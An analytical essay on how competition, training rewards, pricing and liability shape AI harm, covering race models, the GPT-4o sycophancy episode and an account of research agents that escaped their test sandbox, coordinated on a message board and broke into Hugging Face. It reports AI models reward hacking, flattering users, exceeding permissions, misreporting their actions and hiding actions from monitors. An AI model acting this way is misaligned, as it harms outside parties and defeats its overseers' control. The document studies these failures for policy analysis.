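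Probability of disaster = 1 − μ/(en) if μ is less than en, and zero otherwise

When μ and enmity (e) are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance drops to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take greater risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. When μ is 2 and two teams are full enemies, the chance of disaster is zero if neither knows any capabilities, about 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if both know both. A leader has more reason to cut precautions to stay in front when it can see a rival close behind.

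This model is not enough to establish that secrecy makes people safer, because its teams learn about each other's capabilities but not about each other's precautions. Knowing about a rival's precautions could reassure a developer enough to keep its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing tends to promote secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the dangers.

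In later models, the race runs over many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer who follows safety procedures pays a cost in every round and moves more slowly than one who ignores them. The risk of disaster falls only on the unsafe developer and grows with the share of rounds in which it was unsafe. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same game to study how the result depends on who competes against whom.

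All of these models assume that skipping precautions makes a developer faster. Their results follow from that assumption, so they can't confirm it.

### A laboratory race

People don't always do what a model of self-interest predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers play an idealised AI race online, each in the role of a technology company. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338.

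In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

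In a race of average length, which is nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each earn about 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe would each earn about 61 if the maximum risk was 10%, but only about 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. In the two riskier groups, therefore, players who both always chose Unsafe would earn less than half of what they would have earned if both had always chosen Safe.

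Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a separate gamble, would influence the choice. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups.

In the 10% group, they chose it 64% of the time, but this comparison is weak. The researchers added that group after seeing the earlier results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. When the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the maximum risk no longer had a statistically significant effect.

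The clearest other pattern the researchers found was imitation. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 2.4 times as high, controlling for the player's own last choice and position in the race.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in the lead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

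The experiment also can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because every player had a rival. It would have needed a comparison group of players who each developed the same technology alone. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the game left out the harm to outsiders that makes AI races a public concern.

The results apply only loosely to companies. A company has far more than £2 at stake, years to decide, and lawyers, employees and regulators who may object. Results can also depend on who plays. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put frontier language models into the same kind of race and found that the models adopted more extreme policies than people did.

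Imitation is the finding most likely to hold outside the laboratory, because it doesn't depend on the size of the prize. It resembles the feedback that Kilian illustrated with submarine warfare. But stronger evidence would have to come from companies' release decisions.

### Losing control without a villain or an accident

In all of these races, the danger is that a system fails. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how competition could end in catastrophe even if every AI system worked as its owner wanted.

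One argument for putting competition first starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States need taxpayers, so they have reason to keep them fairly content. Voting, strikes and boycotts give people some further control, but they work partly because people are hard to do without.

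If AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, competition will push companies to use it. A company that keeps close human oversight will be slower than one that hands decisions to AI, and may go out of business. Employers also pay taxes on human workers and have to follow safety rules for them, but have few such obligations for AI systems. People who expect a job to disappear stop training for it, which speeds up the shift to AI.

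A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Those companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and so become richer still. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain prosperous for a long time through redistribution or ownership of capital while losing their say over the economy's direction. In a worse version, people could no longer afford land and energy because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

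Each manager in this account makes a defensible decision to stay in business. No one intends harm and no machine malfunctions, so stopping malicious users would not help prevent the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making individual AI systems obey their designers would not be enough either.

The argument depends on AI replacing most human labour, including the new kinds of work that earlier technologies created. It also relies on the disputable claim that institutions serve people because they need human labour. Many countries provide for pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work, so the need for labour can't be the only reason. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these people still depend on taxpayers and voters whom the state needs, and no society has yet tested what happens without those taxpayers and voters.

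Most of the competition in this account is among the companies and states that use AI. If frontier developers agreed to slow down, the transition would take longer, but everyone else would still be under pressure to replace people. The argument therefore supports a structural framing in general more than it supports putting competition between developers first.

### Are structural claims too vague to test?

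"Competition" and "incentives" can explain almost any outcome after the fact. A critic can attribute a model's early release to the race between companies, and a delayed release to the company's fear for its reputation. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that structural risk has vague boundaries if it is defined as risks in which structural causes are especially important.

The answer is to make narrower claims that could turn out to be false. If race dynamics matter, one would expect developers to shorten their testing when a rival is about to launch, and to relax a safeguard more often after a competitor has relaxed the same one. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, labour's share of national income should fall as AI takes over more work.

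*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that every step from an initial failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence. Proving that rivalry between developers shortens testing, for example, wouldn't show that longer testing would have caught anything important.

Even the narrow claims are hard to check. All the frontier developers have rivals, so researchers can't compare them with one that faces no competition. Bengio and colleagues also note that developers keep much of what they know about their models and tests private. People who put competition first therefore rely more on theory than those who start with misuse.

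### Does competition reward reliability?

Competition can also make products safer. Customers leave a supplier whose product fails, and a disaster could lead to regulation of the whole industry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds. One anonymous expert commented that developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" because of the backlash. Another expected market forces to push companies to release models even when they know internally that outsized harm is probable.

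*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model of an AI supply chain to offer a way to reconcile these views. In this supply chain, one developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot sometimes gives customers unqualified legal advice, which costs the agency money and damages its reputation.

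An agency that prevents such errors has lower costs than its competitors and can take sales from them. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profits. The developer may invest too little, because it earns back in fees only part of the value its safety work creates.

The model is good support for the view that competition can reward reliability, but it applies mainly to the businesses that use AI. It has a single developer, so there is no race at the frontier, and it covers only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that the business whose chatbot fails bears the loss.

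The objection works where that last assumption holds. Developers lose customers over a failure when those customers notice it, suffer from it and can go elsewhere. The pressure is much weaker when the victim is someone else, such as the hospital in the malware example. Developers can also benefit from a fault that customers enjoy. One of the 272 experts considered competition a major reason AI systems tell users what they want to hear to keep them engaged. When a failure is catastrophic, customers can leave only after the harm is done.

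## How training, release and pricing decisions cause harm without a malicious user

A fault that customers enjoy can pass a developer's checks and reach the public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT chatbot. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The fault didn't depend on malicious use, and OpenAI hadn't intended it. The company blamed its training and admitted that it should not have released the update.

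### Rewarding approval

In reinforcement learning, developers train a chatbot by scoring its responses to many prompts and adjusting the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. None of these fully captures what the developer wants. If users approve of flattering answers slightly more often than honest ones, training on their approval makes flattery more common.

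In a hypothetical example, an honest answer scores 1.0 on a developer's main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If each signal counts for half, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.70. If approval counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.70, so a modest change in the weights is enough to reverse what the model learns.

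Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). In its first post about the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

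*GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe, who thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, and the explanation includes no comparison with a version that lacked only the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed. The explanation also doesn't estimate how many users were harmed. Lawsuits over ChatGPT's design have since alleged harm to particular people.

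The commercial motive is also an inference. Collecting thumbs-up ratings doesn't prove it, since a charity might collect the same ratings to find out whether its chatbot was helping anyone. But a company that needs people to come back has an extra reason to value whatever pleases them.

### Rewarding finished tasks

Developers also reward models for finishing tasks, often using a program to score the result. The program checks only what its developers thought to check, so a trick may earn the same score as a real solution. If a task has no solution, a trick is the only way to score. Researchers call the use of such tricks reward hacking. About a decade ago, for example, an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

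In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Each agent (a copy of a model working on its own task) was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around both restrictions, shared what they found on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. No human directed them to. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved tasks.

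OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some joined after noting in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, while others withdrew.

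The two accounts differ slightly on the agents' aim. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were trying to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked, because the agents had already found a way to produce the answers. The agents expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained those answers. It didn't, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

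OpenAI also found signs that training had encouraged this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. The training reinforced this cheating, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to what happened in July. That month, the company also reported a related change in another new model, which could work on a task for a long time. Earlier models stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Customers who want a long job done will pay for persistence, so developers have a reason to train for it.

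### What the break-in does not prove

The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and it ran without the safeguards that protect ChatGPT. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who claim no special expertise in AI, argue that every high-profile incident has involved models in tests designed to push them to their limits. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

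This is a reasonable warning against treating the incident as a forecast of what ChatGPT will do. But Hugging Face was not part of the test, and the agents took some of its private data, so it suffered an externality from a product that OpenAI wasn't selling. GPT-4o was a commercial model with safeguards, and it also had a fault, though a much less dramatic one.

The role of training also needs more investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. Wijk and colleagues had only six days on OpenAI's premises and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could redact what they published. They say that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing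 important to their conclusions.

It is also unclear how much of this came from developer incentives. The boat-racing agent cheated without any market competition, and a non-profit laboratory would face the same problem. An October 2026 essay in Social Europe blames the race for advanced AI and companies' narrow metrics, including user approval, engagement and the share of tasks completed. Asma Shora, a researcher writing in the Hindustan Times, adds that companies compete on public tests of capability, so a model that puts safety ahead of reward may fall behind competitors.

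Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems, and the Social Europe essay quotes the company's own diagnosis of "recklessness". The replacement test therefore suggests that the cause wasn't specific to OpenAI. But both companies use similar training methods and face similar competition, so the comparison can't separate those two explanations.

Incentives may have mattered more for the precautions around the models. OpenAI had automated monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used by the work being monitored, a substantial cost. However, OpenAI says it had concentrated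 its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and doesn't say it left these tests out to save money.

Poor communication is better documented. One OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July didn't know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A company under no commercial pressure could make the same mistake, but a company in a hurry has less time to correct it.

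### Releasing a model despite doubts

OpenAI also had a warning before it launched the GPT-4o update, when some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But most of its other tests looked good, and none of them measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to block a release.

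The company also tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred, and their patterns of use. The users seemed to like the model, so OpenAI released it despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". User approval had also influenced the training, so a trial that measured approval was unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to win it.

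OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and began reversing it the following Monday. It had expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance and gave too little detail in the release notes. It then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when trial users liked the model. OpenAI doesn't mention a rival or a deadline in its account, so the case is better evidence of misleading metrics than of a race between developers.

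Anthropic provides the clearest case of a commitment that depends on what rivals do. It had promised to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February 2026 when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes part of the reason, which concerned what would happen if a single developer paused. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

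The worried developer in the two-developer game reasons much the same way when its rival is fast. The reasoning needn't be selfish, because if only the careful developers stop, the careless ones will lead. But every developer can think of itself as careful. A developer that withdraws a promise also hasn't necessarily taken the risk that the promise ruled out. To show that the policy change caused harm, someone would have to identify a model that Anthropic trained under the new policy but would have paused under the old one.

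### Holding a model back

Developers sometimes slow down despite incentives to move fast. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. OpenAI said the new security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

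In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems and repaired the flaws they found.

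Outsiders can more easily see that a company has paused training than what the pause achieved. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

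OpenAI also cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to persist when it met an obstacle. In tests, it sometimes went beyond its permissions and was more likely to mislead users about what it had done, according to the Hungarian news site Origo (*Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki*, 2026).

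These decisions are strong evidence against the view that developers will release anything that sells. They are weaker evidence that developers will put the public's safety ahead of their own interests, because the two often coincided. In July, OpenAI's agents had also taken control of one of the company's own research clusters, which gave it enough reason of its own to improve security. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files will be angry if the agent exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would have hurt paying customers, unlike GPT-4o's fault, which customers liked.

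OpenAI released the model with the likeable fault and withheld Astra, which had the annoying faults. This fits the idea that developers fix what their customers notice, but two cases can't establish a pattern. The decisions may also have differed because OpenAI had promised in the meantime to take its models' behaviour more seriously before a launch, and because Astra was potentially far more dangerous.

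Anthropic's delay in late 2026 is harder to explain by an immediate threat. Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, the company postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller internal research continued. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted a higher standard of safety before starting.

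The delay may still have helped Anthropic's reputation. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Amodei announced it less than two weeks after the company's stock market listing, which raised $81.3 billion. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that both companies also cited their own pauses when they called for stricter rules. That doesn't make the pauses insincere. Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough and that only a law can make every developer comply.

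Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has stopped releasing models altogether. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A week later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies were worried about unreleased models. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, in *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the options under discussion included keeping future models inside the companies and not training more advanced ones at all.

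Keeping a model private would protect the public from some dangers, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was private. A developer that considers safety only when deciding whether to release a model may be acting too late.

It is hard to tell from these cases how often commercial pressure leads managers to overrule doubts about a model, because companies have more reason to publicise their caution than to admit that they rushed. The public learns about a shelved model if the company announces it, and about overruled doubts if the company admits to them or an employee discloses them.

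### What different prices reward

After release, a developer has to decide how to charge for the model. The source of its income affects which behaviour is profitable.

| Source of income | What tends to raise profit | Harm this could encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscriptions | People who keep paying but use little computing | Emotional attachment to a chatbot, and cheaper, less reliable answers |
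| Advertising | More time and attention from users | Flattery, dependence, and advice that favours advertisers |
| Usage fees | More tasks and longer ones | Agents that carry on when they should stop and ask |
| Access below cost | Rapid growth now, with profits later | Weak safeguards, if stronger ones would add expense or deter new users |

These effects are inferred from what each kind of income rewards, and the table leaves out developers' reasons to behave better. A subscriber who feels manipulated can cancel. A business that pays by usage will notice if an agent wastes its money, and advertisers may avoid a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

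The Social Europe essay compares AI companies with social media companies, which it says harmed society by focusing on fast growth and a few narrow metrics. The analogy makes the danger of advertising plausible, since a chatbot that holds people's attention could show them more advertisements. But the argument is about another industry, and more time spent with a chatbot isn't harmful in itself, since people may come back because it is useful.

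The two main cases don't show that pricing caused any harm. OpenAI looked at patterns of use when it tested the GPT-4o update, but its explanation doesn't connect the launch to subscriptions or any other income. Usage fees can't explain the Hugging Face incident either. The agents used an enormous amount of computing, but in an internal test that no customer was paying for.

A developer could measure the effect of pricing by randomly assigning new users to different payment plans, training the model on each group's feedback, and comparing how it then treats each group. Developers already run trials with small groups of users, and could record signs of dependence or bad advice as well as approval. A short trial might still miss harm that develops over months.

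### Cheaper access

A flat price can make intensive use very cheap. In the newsletter post *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, Parekh (2026) estimates that a subscriber who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit would go through about 3 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) in 36 hours. Those tokens would cost about $125 at list prices. If the subscriber could keep this up for 30 days, the total would be $2,500, more than 12 times the price of the plan.

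The estimate, one writer's rough calculation, suggests that the list price can greatly overstate what a determined user has to pay. It doesn't show that the developer sells below cost, because list prices may include a large profit. Most subscribers also probably use far less than the limit, so light users may cover the cost of heavy ones.

Safeguards are harder to afford when prices are low. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring takes 20% extra computing. If monitoring customers took as much, a service that spent $10 on computing per user each month would need to spend another $2. A company with a comfortable profit could absorb that, but one that gives the service away would lose 20% more on each user. OpenAI's estimate comes from training and testing, so monitoring ordinary conversations may be much cheaper.

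Falling prices also change which crimes are profitable. Suppose a fraud succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and brings in $500, so that each attempt earns 50 cents on average. If the model costs 80 cents per attempt, the criminal loses money. If the price falls to 20 cents while the model and his motives stay the same, he makes 30 cents per attempt on average and has a reason to try as often as he can.

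The same fall in price might let a small clinic translate its letters for every patient, or let a student afford a tutor. A developer that cuts its prices usually can't give the discount only to honest people. Whether the public gains depends on how many honest people and how many criminals start using the model because of the lower price, and on how much good or harm they do with it. A developer can count its new customers, but it can't easily tell how many are criminals, or how many would have used a competitor's model instead.

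## How developers' and defenders' incentives set the level of misuse

A criminal who has paid for access to a model still has to get past the developer's safeguards and then the defences of whoever he attacks. Safeguards and defences both cost money, and the people who pay for them often do not suffer when they fail. On this view, the misuse and structural framings describe different parts of one causal chain. Malicious people make the attempts, and the incentives of developers and defenders largely determine how many attempts succeed and how much damage they do.

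In the hospital example, a change in the extortionist's motives, the developer's customer checks or the hospital's budget might have prevented the harm.

### Bank fraud and accident law

Security researchers made this argument about ordinary computers long before the current debate about AI. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) argued that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. A system is especially likely to fail when the person guarding it doesn't suffer from the failure.

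Anderson and Moore's main example is card fraud. In the United States, a bank generally had to refund a disputed transaction unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually avoid paying by insisting that their cash machines were secure and that any customer who complained was mistaken or lying. Yet they spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud, even though avoiding refunds should have saved them money. Anderson and Moore argue that staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. Banks in the two countries differed in other ways too, so the comparison is better as an illustration of how liability affects security than as a measurement of the effect.

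Buyers often can't correct the problem because they can't tell which software is secure. Anderson and Moore compare this to a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer at most about $1,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to about $1,000. Similarly, software companies have little reason to pay for security that customers can't see. A business choosing an AI model has even less reason to check how well it resists criminal misuse, since the victims are usually other people.

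In the economics of accident law, a precaution is cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents (Shavell, 2000, *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*). A $500 lock that removes a 1% chance of losing $100,000 is cost-justified because it prevents $1,000 of expected harm. Someone who has to pay for all the harm they cause will buy the lock out of self-interest, but someone who has to pay for only a third of it won't.

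### A model of one developer's safeguards

The same reasoning applies to a developer. Suppose it can choose between three levels of safeguards, with these invented costs in millions of dollars a year:

| Safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Harm that remains | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Strong | 35 | 5 | 40 |

Society does best with strong safeguards. They cost 25 more than basic ones but prevent another 35 of harm, so they are cost-justified.

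The developer pays for the safeguards but bears only a share s of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and damage to its reputation. If its managers care about the victims, s is higher. Its total cost is 100s with no safeguards, 10 + 40s with basic ones, and 35 + 5s with strong ones. So it chooses none if s is below 1/6, basic ones if s is between 1/6 and 5/7, and strong ones only if s is above 5/7, or about 71%.

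In the model, the harm is 20 times as high with no safeguards as with strong ones, even though the criminals and their motives are the same. Making developers bear more of the harm can have a large effect or none. Raising their share from 15% to 20% reduces the harm from 100 to 40, but raising it further to 70% does not reduce the harm any more. If developers could choose from more than three levels of safeguards, the harm would fall more gradually as their share rose.

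### When customers and criminals can go elsewhere

Strong safeguards also block some honest requests. If there is no other model to use, a customer will probably reword the request or put up with the refusal. But if there is a rival, some customers will take all their business to it. Suppose this loses the developer 15 in profit, so that strong safeguards now cost it 50. The developer's own totals are then:

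| Share of harm it bears | No safeguards | Basic | Strong, no rival | Strong, with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 14 | 35.5 | 50.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| 80% | 80 | 42 | 39 | 54 |
| 100% | 100 | 50 | 40 | 55 |

When the developer has a rival, it never chooses strong safeguards, even if it bears all the harm, because basic ones always cost it less. Strong safeguards would still be best for society. The profit of 15 that the developer would lose goes to the rival, so it isn't a loss to society as long as the rival serves the customers equally well.

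This is the same kind of trap as in the two-developer game. If every developer had to use strong safeguards, customers would gain nothing by leaving, and the cost to each developer would fall back to 35. The result depends on how many customers would leave. If the developer lost less than 10 in profit from customers leaving, full responsibility for the harm would still make it choose strong safeguards.

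Malicious users may also leave for models with weak safeguards or none. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Democratizing cybercrime* mentions WormGPT and WolfGPT, whose makers deliberately released them without safeguards. It also reports that in early 2025 researchers testing DeepSeek, a Chinese model, got past its safeguards every time, although more recent findings suggest a slight improvement.

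This changes what society gains from strong safeguards, which cost an additional 25 and prevent an additional 35 in harm. If more than two-sevenths of that harm (10 out of 35) happens through another model instead, the safeguards are no longer worth the extra cost. But a developer that is fully responsible for harm done with its own model would still count all 35 as prevented, because victims of a crime committed with a rival's model would have no claim against the developer. If its honest customers stayed, it would pay for strong safeguards even if they mostly moved the harm to other models.

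A developer may therefore keep its safeguards too weak because honest customers might leave. Its safeguards can also be stricter than their benefit justifies if the criminals they block switch to another model. Blocking them can still be useful, since a criminal who switches to a less capable model may do less damage. To measure this effect, researchers would have to follow malicious users from one model to another, but each developer can see only what happens on its own models.

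### Harm that a developer can't pay for

An expected harm of $100 million a year could come from thousands of small frauds or from a 1% chance each year of a single attack that costs $10 billion. Suppose basic safeguards reduce the chance of such an attack to 0.4% and strong ones to 0.05%. The expected harm is the same as in the original model, but the developer may be unable to pay for the damage if the attack happens.

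Even if the law makes a developer with $2 billion in assets liable for all the damage, it can pay for only a fifth, so it chooses basic safeguards. It would choose none with less than about $1.7 billion, and strong ones only with more than $7.1 billion.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) found that people and companies who can't pay for all the damage they might cause take too little care and buy too little insurance. Shavell (2005) adds that they engage in the dangerous activity too often. An AI company, for example, could release a model that it would have kept private if it had to pay for all the possible damage.

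Shavell's 1986 article finds that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires strong safeguards, a developer that has them pays only 35, while one with basic safeguards still expects to pay 10 + 40s. The developer now chooses strong safeguards once s passes 5/8, so assets of $6.25 billion are enough. But a court can apply this rule well only if it knows which safeguards a careful developer would have used.

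Victims must also be able to identify the developer and sue. If they can do so in only half of all cases, a fully responsible developer expects to pay for only 50% of the harm, so it again chooses basic safeguards. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with safety rules on four points: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

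AI developers usually know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability, but some of the possible harms are ruinous or hard to trace, which favours regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that neither works perfectly alone and that using both is generally best. The paper is about accidents, though. Attackers look for ways around new precautions, so a safeguard that leaves only 5 of harm this year may leave more next year.

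### Why victims stay easy to attack

Many organisations spend little on security because they assume that attackers have too little to gain from them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls these "trailing-edge organizations" and argues that AI will make this assumption unsafe, because small organisations become worth attacking if attacks become cheaper. Attackers will also be able to exploit flaws sooner, so these organisations will need to fix them faster than even today's best defenders do.

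Some of the harm is also an externality. Suppose better maintenance would cost a hospital $2 million a year and prevent $3 million in expected harm, $1 million of it to the hospital and $2 million to its patients. Society would gain a net $1 million, but the hospital would lose a net $1 million, so it may not improve its maintenance.

Victims bear much of the damage themselves. In 2021 the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid hackers a $4.4 million ransom. According to *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, ransomware victims also face disrupted operations, legal fees, recovery work and damaged reputations. This gives companies a strong reason to protect themselves, but much less reason to protect others. Anderson and Moore cite an observation from 2000 that a computer owner might pay $20 to stop a virus wiping his own disk, but not to stop it using his machine to attack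 someone else.

One careless member can also expose a whole group. Anderson and Moore compare this to a medieval city under siege, where each family guards a stretch of the wall and the laziest family determines how safe the city is. Other kinds of protection depend on everyone's combined effort or on a single expert. In software, one careless programmer can introduce a flaw, but every additional tester improves the chance of finding it.

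Weak defences also affect how much criminals need AI. *Beyond the Hype*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that criminals have an almost unlimited supply of vulnerable victims, so they generally stick to methods that work. They innovate only when it increases their profits or when better defences have reduced those profits. This suggests that AI may add little to some crimes now, but that criminals may turn to it as defences improve.

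If defenders in the safeguard model halved the damage at every level, the totals for society would be 50 with no safeguards, 30 with basic ones and 37.5 with strong ones. Basic safeguards would then be the best choice. The lowest total would fall from 40 to 30, so improving the defences would be worthwhile if it cost less than $10 million a year.

Defences are most valuable where safeguards are missing. Halving the damage saves 50 units if the developer has no safeguards, but only 2.5 if it has strong ones. This is a good reason to invest in defences against criminals who use openly released models.

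### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should prioritize resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI mostly amplifies weaknesses that societies already have, so the main protection against misuse has to lie outside the model.

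Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal someone's password. He might use AI to read social media profiles, choose an employee to target and write her a persuasive message. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and no single request reveals that he is combining them to commit fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training models to refuse harmful requests can deter casual offenders, but expect determined ones to get around it.

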